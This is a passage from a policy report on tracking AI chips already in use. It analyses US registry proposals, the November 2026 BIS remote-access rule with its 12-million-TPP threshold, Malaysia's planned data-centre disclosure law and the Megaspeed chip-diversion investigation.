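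Transfers between foreign organisations are the main legal obstacle. US law already requires American organisations to report transfers of some items, such as military technology, but it had no precedent for making two foreign organisations report a sale to each other. Cheng suggests expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American supplies, including future chips. Cheng expects allied governments to object strongly to this as American surveillance. Asking foreign owners to declare chips they already have would probably provoke the same objection, and there would be no new sale to justify the request.

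The other obstacle was money. A president could order BIS to create the registry, but BIS was badly short of funds, and Congress would generally have to approve more. Cheng thought Congress too deadlocked to pass a registration law soon. The report argues that registration would have little direct effect on innovation because it restricts nothing, but acknowledges that a registry would make later restrictions easier, including limits on how much compute an organisation may have. That gives owners of existing chips a reason to be wary.

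### A non-profit register with a deposit on every chip

A month later Adam Jones, in *OHGOOD* (2024), proposed giving the job to an international non-profit. The name stands for the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. Manufacturers would send it each new chip's identifier, and owners would report sales and rentals within about seven days. The buyer would have to confirm each sale, because otherwise a seller could claim to have sold chips it still had. Owners would also report lost or destroyed chips.

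The register would be public by default, unlike the secret reports to BIS. Publication would help make it complete, because a journalist or former employee could notice that a company had left out a building full of chips. Jones accepts that publication could also help thieves, and suggests delaying it or withholding sensitive details.

A non-profit cannot compel anyone to register, so Jones considers treaties, national laws and a deposit. For the deposit, a manufacturer would pay in about 5% of the price of each new chip. The chip's owner would get the money back in, for example, five yearly instalments, as long as the registration was accurate. On a $25,000 H100, the deposit would be $1,250, or $250 a year. Random checks would catch some false entries, and if an instalment went unclaimed, the authorities would contact the last known owner. The scheme would need the cooperation of only a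 few manufacturers, but it would make it more expensive for small AI companies to enter the market.

The deposit gives the owner of an older chip no reason to register it, because nobody paid a deposit when the chip was new. A government could instead pay those owners to register. Paying $250 a chip for the 20 million chips shipped by the end of 2025 would cost about $5 billion a year, and smugglers would presumably still not register theirs.

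Jones proposes no procedure for counting chips already sold, but notes when discussing borderline chip models that it is much harder to track down a chip and add it to a register than to remove one. That is an argument for starting soon and with a broad definition.

The proposal would also stop tracking chips that pass to low-risk owners, such as people who buy a graphics card for games. A high-risk buyer who later acquired one would have to register it again. The same rule could apply to chips sold before the register opened. A company assembling a large cluster from second-hand chips would then have to declare them, even if no earlier owner had. The rule would still not cover a company that had finished its cluster before the start date.

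### The 2026 bills concentrate on models

Congress returned to AI regulation in 2026, but focused mainly on the companies that develop models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, lists the bill's main duties as publishing information about models, managing risks, undergoing independent audits, reporting incidents and making regular assessments. The list does not include declaring chips or clusters.

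*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes thresholds based on compute, revenue and spending that determine which developers the bill covers. A new under secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds and would receive "incident reports and registrations".

The bill would also allow the Commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials enforcing a suspension would want to know which chips the company could still use, including any it rented from others. A record of clusters would help, but it would need to show who was renting them. The 2023 order did not ask cluster owners to report this.

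Another bill that WLRN describes, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for tracking AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) and verifying who built them.

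## The United States rule of November 2026 and chips already installed abroad

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that affects some chips already installed abroad. It took effect that day as an interim final rule, which means it binds companies while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. Some data centres will have to tell BIS about chips they installed years ago if they want to keep their customers, although the rule doesn't create a registry.

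US export controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could still rent time on those chips abroad. According to a law-firm blog post in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced US AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions this way.

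### The threshold is 758 H100s

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran, and their foreign subsidiaries. The Singapore branch of a Shanghai company, for example, counts as Chinese.

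BIS did not say how many chips this is, but the National Law Review blog post converts it to H100s. The post puts the TPP of one H100 at 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At $25,000 each, 758 H100s cost about $19 million. The threshold in Biden's 2023 order was roughly 66 times higher, at about 50,000 H100s. The order counted the chips in a cluster, whereas the new rule counts only the computing power that Chinese and other listed companies can use. A data centre in Norway with 100,000 H100s and no such customers does not have to report the chips.

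It is unclear whether BIS will combine the compute a data centre provides to all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm alert, describes the threshold as compute provided to "companies", which suggests a combined total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm alert, advises operators to track compute "per customer group", which may mean a separate total for each group. A data centre that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would exceed the threshold only on the first reading.

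The rule also has two large exclusions. The first is for data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule. The second is for compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, as long as the supplier files details with BIS. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this second exclusion, since it gives operators serving such systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

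BIS claims authority over chips long after they leave the United States, and over many that were never in the country. It relies on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which Cheng had suggested expanding. According to a client summary in the National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made chip covered by that rule stays under US export regulations even after a foreign company builds it into a server.

### Existing customers get 90 days

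A data centre that was already giving Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Applying by that date is not enough, and BIS decides applications case by case.

An operator that misses the deadline and keeps serving its customers will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Losing access to new chips could put a cloud company that buys them every year out of business, but it matters less to a company that has no room for more chips and plans to run its existing ones until they wear out.

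The applications will give BIS some information about the existing stock of chips. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese companies rent about 560,000 H100-equivalents outside China (a fifth of 2.8 million). Even if operators applied for licences for all of these, the applications would cover less than 3% of the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2025. The real share will be smaller, because some of the rented chips are in the United States and some belong to operators below the threshold.

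### A change of customer counts as a transfer

An operator with no Chinese customers in November 2026 does not have to do anything by February. But if it later gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, the rule treats the change as a transfer of the chips, even though they haven't moved, so the operator needs permission from BIS first. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export.

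Existing chips are therefore neither exempt nor registered. Their owners can keep using them as before but need a licence to switch to a restricted use, and BIS has no list showing which owners might switch.

Some of these owners may not know about the restriction. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers that ship chips without a licence have had to warn the recipient that a later change of use may need BIS's permission, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A company that bought 1,000 H100s from a reseller in 2024 got no such warning, and nobody is required to send it one now.

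Chips that previously needed no licence and were already in transit on 19 November could complete their journey under the old rules if they arrived by 19 December. They are still subject to the restriction on later changes of use.

### Adding up linked sites

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. The links can be purely digital. If an operator runs eight such sites and a Chinese customer uses 100 H100s at each, the total is 800 and the operator needs a licence.

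This covers scattered capacity much better than Biden's order did, because the order counted only machines in one data centre, but it still depends on the sites being linked. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,500 in total, with every operator just under the threshold. If the company then connected the sites to train one model, BIS might regard them as linked, but each operator would probably know only about its own 750.

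Operators also have some room to rearrange their systems. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The law firm expects the threshold and the aggregation method to be key subjects of industry comments.

### Suppliers do most of the checking

BIS relies heavily on suppliers to find out who is renting the chips. Before shipping, a supplier should obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls those customers, even indirectly. The supplier must be able to show this information to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a restricted use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

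These checks can reveal how a data centre uses its old chips, because the threshold applies to all the compute it provides to Chinese companies. An operator buying 100 new chips may therefore have to explain who is using the 2,000 it already has.

However, an operator that stops buying chips will not face these questions. The supplier also keeps the information unless BIS asks for it, so officials do not automatically get a list of data centres and their customers. And the supplier is checking who owns the operator's customers, which the operator may know only from forms the customers filled in.

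### BIS says part of this was already law

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS now says that this already covered data-centre capacity if a Chinese company bought the chips or was their exclusive or main remote user, meaning that it used more than 50%. This reading also matters for chips installed before November 2026.

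The old and new tests can give opposite results, because the old test measures the share of a data centre's capacity that a company uses, while the new one measures the amount. If a small data centre has 100 H100s and a Chinese company rents 60, the company uses 60% of the capacity but only about 950,000 TPP. That is 8% of the new threshold, yet on BIS's reading the chips may have needed a licence when the supplier shipped them in 2024.

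Several law firms object that this makes the rule retroactive. The National Law Review blog post mocks the idea that renting compute to China was always illegal and the industry hadn't noticed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

Their best evidence is BIS's earlier position that providing computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under the export regulations. BIS took this position in a January 2009 opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a cloud company ships no goods, software or technology to its user. The article concludes that, before the new rule, US export controls did not stop data centres from renting compute to customers in restricted countries.

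BIS also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The firm questions whether the 2018 export-control statute lets BIS regulate a service that one foreign company provides to another.

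BIS has a reasonable argument. The 2009 opinion was about a cloud company providing a service, while the 2023 restriction was about a supplier exporting a chip. A supplier that sent 1,000 chips to Malaysia, knowing that a Chinese company would use nearly all of them, did export something, and one could fairly describe the chips as "for" that company. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

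That argument is stronger for such clear cases than for ordinary cloud companies. BIS had not said in 2023 that "for an entity" included renting, and a company reading its earlier opinions had good reason to think renting was allowed. It is even harder to argue that companies should have known about the 50% figure.

The dispute also affects how many operators will come forward. Suppose a Chinese company uses 1,200 of an operator's 2,000 H100s. To keep that customer, the operator would have to apply for a licence and describe an arrangement that BIS may think has been illegal since the day the chips arrived. The operator may prefer to end the contract and say nothing. BIS encourages companies in this position to report themselves voluntarily, but Katten recommend talking to a lawyer first. A promise not to penalise past rentals would have made it safer for operators to declare them.

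### An operator with 2,000 older chips

For example, an operator in Japan that bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents 800 of them to a Chinese company would need a licence by 17 February 2027. The tenant has access to 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP, about 6% over the threshold. The arrangement was probably legal before November 2026, even on BIS's reading of the old rule, because the tenant uses only 40% of the chips, provided that it had not bought them itself.

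The result changes if the chips are older A100s. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so 800 of them total only about 4 million, and even all 2,000 would total only about 10 million. The table shows how the two tests apply for different chip types and tenant shares.

| Chips the tenant uses | Compute provided | Above 12 million TPP? | More than 50% of the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of 2,000 H100s | 11.1 million TPP | No | No |
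| 800 of 2,000 H100s | 12.7 million TPP | Yes | No |
| 1,100 of 2,000 H100s | 17.4 million TPP | Yes | Yes |
| 800 of 2,000 A100s | 4.0 million TPP | No | No |
| 1,100 of 2,000 A100s | 5.5 million TPP | No | Yes |

If the operator with 800 rented H100s applies for the licence, BIS will learn about the tenant and those 800 chips. The operator has no general duty to declare the other 1,200 chips, because they serve customers that the rule does not cover, but BIS could ask about them while considering the application.

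The operator can also take back 43 chips, which would leave the tenant with 757 H100s, or about 11.98 million TPP. The operator would then not need a licence under the new threshold, so BIS would receive no application and might never learn that any of the 2,000 chips exist. Ending the contract would have the same effect.

Moving 300 of the tenant's chips to another building would not avoid the rule if the operator ran the two sites as one system. Renting the chips to a Singaporean reseller that passed the compute on to the same Chinese company would not avoid it either, because the rule also covers indirect access.

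If the operator takes back the 43 chips and the tenant asks for them again in 2028, handing them over would push the total back above 12 million TPP and count as a transfer. The operator would need BIS's permission first, even though the chips had been in the same racks for four years.

### Monthly reports on five countries

BIS also wants to know more about shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to these countries or transfer the chips within them. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for certain approved companies.

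In the five countries, the supplier does not need a licence if the final recipient is a US company or the subsidiary of one. It has to send BIS a monthly report instead, by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review summary lists what the report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the final destination and any additional end users
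- the export-control classification of the chips
- the product name and the manufacturer's product code
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

This is close to a registry entry for each new sale. But the list does not include serial numbers, so an inspector who found 500 H100s in a warehouse could not use the reports to tell which shipment they came from. BIS also could not run Avellar and Grunewald's random checks from these reports alone.

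The reports also leave out chips that were already installed abroad. Suppose a US cloud company installed 30,000 H100s in Thailand in 2025 and receives another 5,000 in January 2027. The supplier's report, due on 1 February, will list only the 5,000. Even if BIS added up every report for the next three years, the total would not include the 30,000.

Some old chips will enter the records when they change hands, as under Cheng's proposal. If the cloud company sells 2,000 of its 2025 chips to another US company in Thailand, the sale is a transfer within the country and requires a report. If the buyer is a Thai company, the seller needs a licence. Either way, BIS learns about those 2,000 chips but not about the remaining 28,000.

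Even for new chips, the reports show only cumulative shipments, as BIS's older shipping records do. BIS would also have to combine the reports with its licence records to cover non-American buyers.

BIS could have asked each recipient how many advanced chips it already held in the country on 19 November, and later reports would then have updated that number. This would have required a census of US companies' holdings in five countries, a much smaller job than a worldwide census, since a few large cloud companies probably own most of those chips.

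### The 2025 rule would have made some companies count their chips

The November rule also formally abolished the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had published it in January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and for small orders.

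The licence requirement applied to exports and transfers, so chips that were already installed could stay where they were without a licence if their use did not change. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Payper's *BIS issues interim final rule* reports that shipments previously exempt from licensing could go ahead if they were on board a carrier on 15 May 2025 and arrived by 16 June.

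These dates gave buyers four months to import chips under the old rules, and the rule would not have required them to declare what they had bought. The exception for small orders also did not count earlier purchases. It allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, so a company that already owned 10,000 H100s could still have received another 1,700 every year.

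Existing chips would have mattered a great deal for some large companies, however. A US or allied cloud company could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

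BIS's conditions measured the 25% that a company could put outside the group against the total TPP of all the advanced chips it owned, including those bought before the rule. A company that owned 400,000 H100-equivalents could put up to 100,000 outside the group and up to 28,000 in any one country there. To prove that it was within the limits, it would have needed an inventory of all 400,000 by country.

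The authorisation also required companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under it. Together with the inventory, this could have given BIS a fairly good record of where the largest cloud companies kept their chips. The record would have covered only companies that applied, but they had a strong reason to apply because they would otherwise have had to seek a licence for each large shipment to most countries. The November 2026 rule gives companies no similar incentive to count chips already installed.

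A company that already had 35% of its computing power outside the approved group on the first day would have been over the limit. Under the condition, it could not "transfer or install" more than 25% there, which seems to rule out adding more but does not clearly require it to remove chips already running. It could have got back under the limit by building faster at home.

Industry also had broader objections to the rule. In comments filed in April 2025, the trade association for US chip companies, SIA (2025), criticised its complexity and called some of its provisions impractical. In May 2025, before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS therefore never tested whether cloud companies could produce a reliable inventory of their existing chips, or how long that would take.

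## Malaysia and Megaspeed: a government asks who holds the chips

Malaysia is one of the five countries where the US rule of November 2026 requires a licence or a monthly report for new AI chips. The Malaysian government has never counted the chips already in the country, but that month it announced a law that would make data centres disclose them. The announcement came during a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had reportedly imported 136,000 Nvidia chips into Malaysia and Indonesia. US investigators suspect that some of those chips went on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

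### The 2025 permit covers only chips that leave

In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia had no permit system that could do this. In June 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) confirmed that servers with Nvidia chips were still not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Bernama's *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips*.

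MITI then introduced a permit for exporting powerful US-origin AI chips or moving them through Malaysia to another country. Its notice, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), is dated 14 July 2025 and took effect immediately. The Straits Times dates the permit to July 2026, but a version of the same story in The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), gives July 2025.

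In November 2026, the ministry confirmed in CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* that bringing chips into Malaysia still requires no permit or licence. Permit records can therefore show some of the chips that left but not how many arrived, which officials would also need to know to work out how many remain.

Even the record of departures may have gaps. The notice refers to "all exports", but the directive behind it uses a clause about weapons of mass destruction. Under that clause, exporters must notify MITI 30 days ahead if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips may support a weapons programme. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, interprets this to mean that an exporter with no such suspicion doesn't have to notify anyone. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie,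 was unsure how closely MITI would look at chips going to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. MITI seems to take the broader view, since it repeated in November 2026 that anyone exporting such chips needs a permit.

A company that deliberately breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.9 million). That is the price of fewer than 200 H100s, but individuals can also go to prison for up to ten years.

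### The disclosure plan of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the government would legally require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He also wanted to know where each data centre was, who operated it and which large cloud companies were behind it, according to Malaysiakini's Chinese-language report *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026).

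Johari told reporters that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. But six days later he said he had not yet seen documents showing that any tenant had done this, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

Later in November Johari narrowed the plan to GPUs under US export control. This may not matter much at first, because US controls begin at about a tenth of an H100's performance and so cover most chips used to train large models. But US officials would then decide which chips Malaysia counts. If they raised their threshold, some chips still in Malaysia would drop out of its records.

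On 1 December Johari told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysian officials want the list so that they can create registry entries and customs can check whether the equipment later leaves the country.

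Washington may not have a complete list to give him. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through intermediaries. The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 but still had to ask Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Malaysia's Digital Ministry is drafting the law, the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, and expects to introduce it in parliament in 2027 if the government approves. If the law took effect at the end of 2027 and Malaysia's stock of chips grew at the world rate, the stock would have nearly tripled since the announcement.

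### 55 working data centres, but more holders than that

Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are operating and 62 are still being planned or built. Together they could eventually draw about 23,500 megawatts (MW), according to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*. That averages about 200 MW per project, twice the size at which Epoch AI generally starts tracking a site.

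The buildings are therefore easy to find, and a census of 55 sites seems manageable. The ministry already plans to contact all 117 projects about the US rules and could ask in the same letter how many chips they hold. Operators would probably be free to ignore the question until the bill becomes law. At the 62 unfinished sites, the government could register chips as they arrive if the law takes effect before the sites open.

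Counting the chips' owners is harder. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, is a tenant in other companies' data centres, so a list of the 55 operators might not include it. Some of the 55 may have no AI chips, and chips in university laboratories or company server rooms could be outside the approved projects.

The Digital Ministry gave a much lower figure in October 2026, when it told parliament that the government's Data Centre Task Force had approved 27 projects by July, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*. The two totals presumably count different kinds of approval. The new law will need its own definition of a data centre, and a narrow one could exclude many sites.

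### Why the ministry lacks the data

The ministry had no import permits to consult, and Royce Tan, the MBSB Research analyst, described two other obstacles. Operators had never had to report their customers and had mostly promised them confidentiality.

A legal duty to report could deal with the confidentiality agreements, but tenants would have to file too, because a colocation operator may not know what its tenants have installed. Tan thinks the immediate priority should be a secure and confidential way to report, so that the authorities can identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. Confidential reporting may be hard to combine with the public registry that Johari mentioned to parliament.

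Malaysia already has one useful source, its customs records. Journalists used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, compiled by the company Big Trade Data, to estimate Megaspeed's imports. If outsiders can do this for one importer, the government should be able to do it for the others.

Like US shipping records, customs records cannot show where the chips are today, and the importer may be a distributor that resells them. Still, officials could use the records to decide whom to ask, then compare the answers with the imports.

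### What the law might leave out

Johari did not say whether data centres would have to report chip models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.

An entry for 10,000 GPUs that didn't give the chip model could mean A100s, with a combined TPP of about 50 million, or B300s, with 540 million. Inspectors would need serial numbers to match machines to import records. Without inspections, officials could check the declarations against little except customs data and electricity use, which is only a rough guide to the number of chips.

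It is also unclear whether data centres must declare chips they imported before the law. Johari has said they must disclose the number they "import", which could refer to past shipments, future ones or both. If a company imported 5,000 H100s in 2025 and imports another 1,000 in 2028, it might have to report 6,000 or only 1,000. If only future shipments count, every chip that Megaspeed brought into Malaysia by 2025 would be exempt.

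Johari wants supervision to continue after a data centre has been approved, so the 55 operating sites will probably have to report something. But a rule about imports still wouldn't cover sales inside the country, such as a tenant in Johor selling 2,000 of its older chips to another tenant in Selangor.

### Megaspeed's imports and what Nvidia saw

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to check even one company's holdings. It started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that the company had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors. The newspaper also found more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, as recounted in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia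 customer Megaspeed’s unit*.

Bloomberg published a larger total in December 2025. According to its findings, as reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, including 136,000 GPUs. More than half of the hardware was from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line at the time, which includes the B200. When Nvidia's staff visited the data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs.

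| Evidence | What it covers | Number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Customs records | Imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, 2023 to November 2025 | 136,000 |
| Nvidia's visits to data centres | Blackwell GPUs on site | A few thousand |
| Nvidia's visits to warehouses | GPUs in storage | Not published |
| Megaspeed's own inventory | All its GPUs | Not published |

If more than half of the GPUs were also Blackwells, over 60,000 of them were not in the data centres when Nvidia visited, though they may still have been in the two countries. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. But the official would not say whether the number in storage matched the number missing from the data centres, so outsiders cannot check Nvidia's conclusion.

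Some delay between import and installation is normal, and Epoch AI allows about three months between a chip's sale and its first use. But most of the Blackwell chips had been in the region for over six months when Bloomberg published its findings. Megaspeed may have been waiting for space or electricity. It later lost at least one site. Bridge Data Centres told lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned 68.4 MW reserved for Megaspeed at a Malaysian facility to another cloud company.

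In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said publicly that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be", as quoted by Crypto News Navigator. It had put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list five months earlier, but the customs records show another batch of Blackwell chips arriving that November. These may have come from earlier orders or from an intermediary's stock, in which case Nvidia's decision to stop selling did not immediately stop deliveries.

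### Investigators' suspicions and Megaspeed's denial

In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, who then ran the company. It is unclear whether they counted any chips in Malaysia or Indonesia. The US Justice Department later took over the investigation as a criminal case. A joint statement by the two US departments on 17 November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

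On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything under US export control, and Commerce will normally refuse one (Qazinform, *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*, 2026). Commerce can blacklist a company if there is a risk that it will divert chips, without proving that it already has.

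Singapore's police are investigating companies that sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia. They want to know whether the servers then went on to a destination the companies had not declared.

On 10 November Johari said the Malaysian government had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, because nobody had given the ministry evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. But three days later MITI announced that it was working with customs to find out whether any chips Speedmatrix imported had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that any had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. This offers limited reassurance, because the government didn't know who was importing the chips.

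Megaspeed rejects the accusations. In December 2025 it said that BIS, MITI and Nvidia had made several on-site inspections over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. MITI disputed this in November 2026, saying that it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that any visits to the data centres were routine monitoring. The Business Times asked MITI which sites it had visited and what it had found, but had received no answer by publication.

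Both sides could be right about what happened during the visits. Officials could have walked through a data centre, seen nothing illegal, and never compared the machines with a list of imports. Such a visit would support Megaspeed's statement that officials found no evidence, but it would not account for 136,000 GPUs.

In his opening statement to a closed-door congressional hearing on 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). Two days later he told a Senate committee that recent press reports had raised new questions and that he wanted a thorough investigation, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.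 At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about having counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### What a count on one day can show

Megaspeed announced on 12 November 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. It did not disclose how many it owned or which models. The inventory could settle part of the dispute, but only if the lawyers have a reliable list to compare it with.

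A company's expected stock is the number of chips it has received minus the number it has sold, returned or scrapped. If it received 10,000 chips and can document the sale of 600, inspectors should find 9,400. If they find 9,100, the company has to explain the other 300. Inspectors who didn't know about the original 10,000 couldn't tell from the count whether any chips were missing.

A shortfall would not prove smuggling either, because the missing chips might be at another site, in transit or away for repair. Megaspeed's customs total covers both Malaysia and Indonesia, so even a perfect count of every data centre in Malaysia could come out tens of thousands of chips short. Officials in the two countries would have to share their results and ideally count on the same day. Otherwise they could double-count or miss chips that moved between the countries.

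If the law firm found all 136,000 GPUs in December 2026 and their serial numbers matched the sellers' records, that would be strong evidence that none had left for good. It wouldn't show where they were in November 2025, when Nvidia said they were all in the right place, because a chip could have spent months elsewhere and come back. It also wouldn't show where they would be in January 2027. Repeated counts at unpredictable times would reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it.

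Even if an inventory found every chip present, it would not show who had been renting the chips. Thairath reports that Nvidia has said Megaspeed's cloud services comply with US export rules. Investigators would need customer contracts and usage records to check that claim.

### A serial number from Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters used a serial number to identify a rack of Nvidia hardware at a Shanghai data centre project. They found the number in a Chinese company's loan documents for the rack and entered it into a public warranty database. The database listed the rack as a GB300 NVL72, which contains 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, made by Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan. It is illegal to ship the chips to China without a US licence.

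The search ended there because Gigabyte would not say who had bought the rack or when, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. With a registry, investigators could have identified the last declared owner, who would then have had to explain where the rack went. A second company had listed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site but gave no serial numbers, so reporters could not trace them in the same way.

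The company that pledged the rack says it is a service provider to Megaspeed, and Alice Huang has ties to investors in the project. But Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the hardware there. Warren told the Senate hearing that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai, a stronger claim than Bloomberg's evidence supports. An obvious next step would be to compare the rack's serial number with Megaspeed's purchase records.

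The Malaysian government may soon make its own count harder. It has promised to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the blacklisted companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. If Speedmatrix has to leave, its machines will go into storage, move to another site or pass to a new owner. Officials could record the serial numbers before anyone unplugs the machines, but have not announced a plan to do so.

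## Surveys of existing data centres in the European Union, the United States and China

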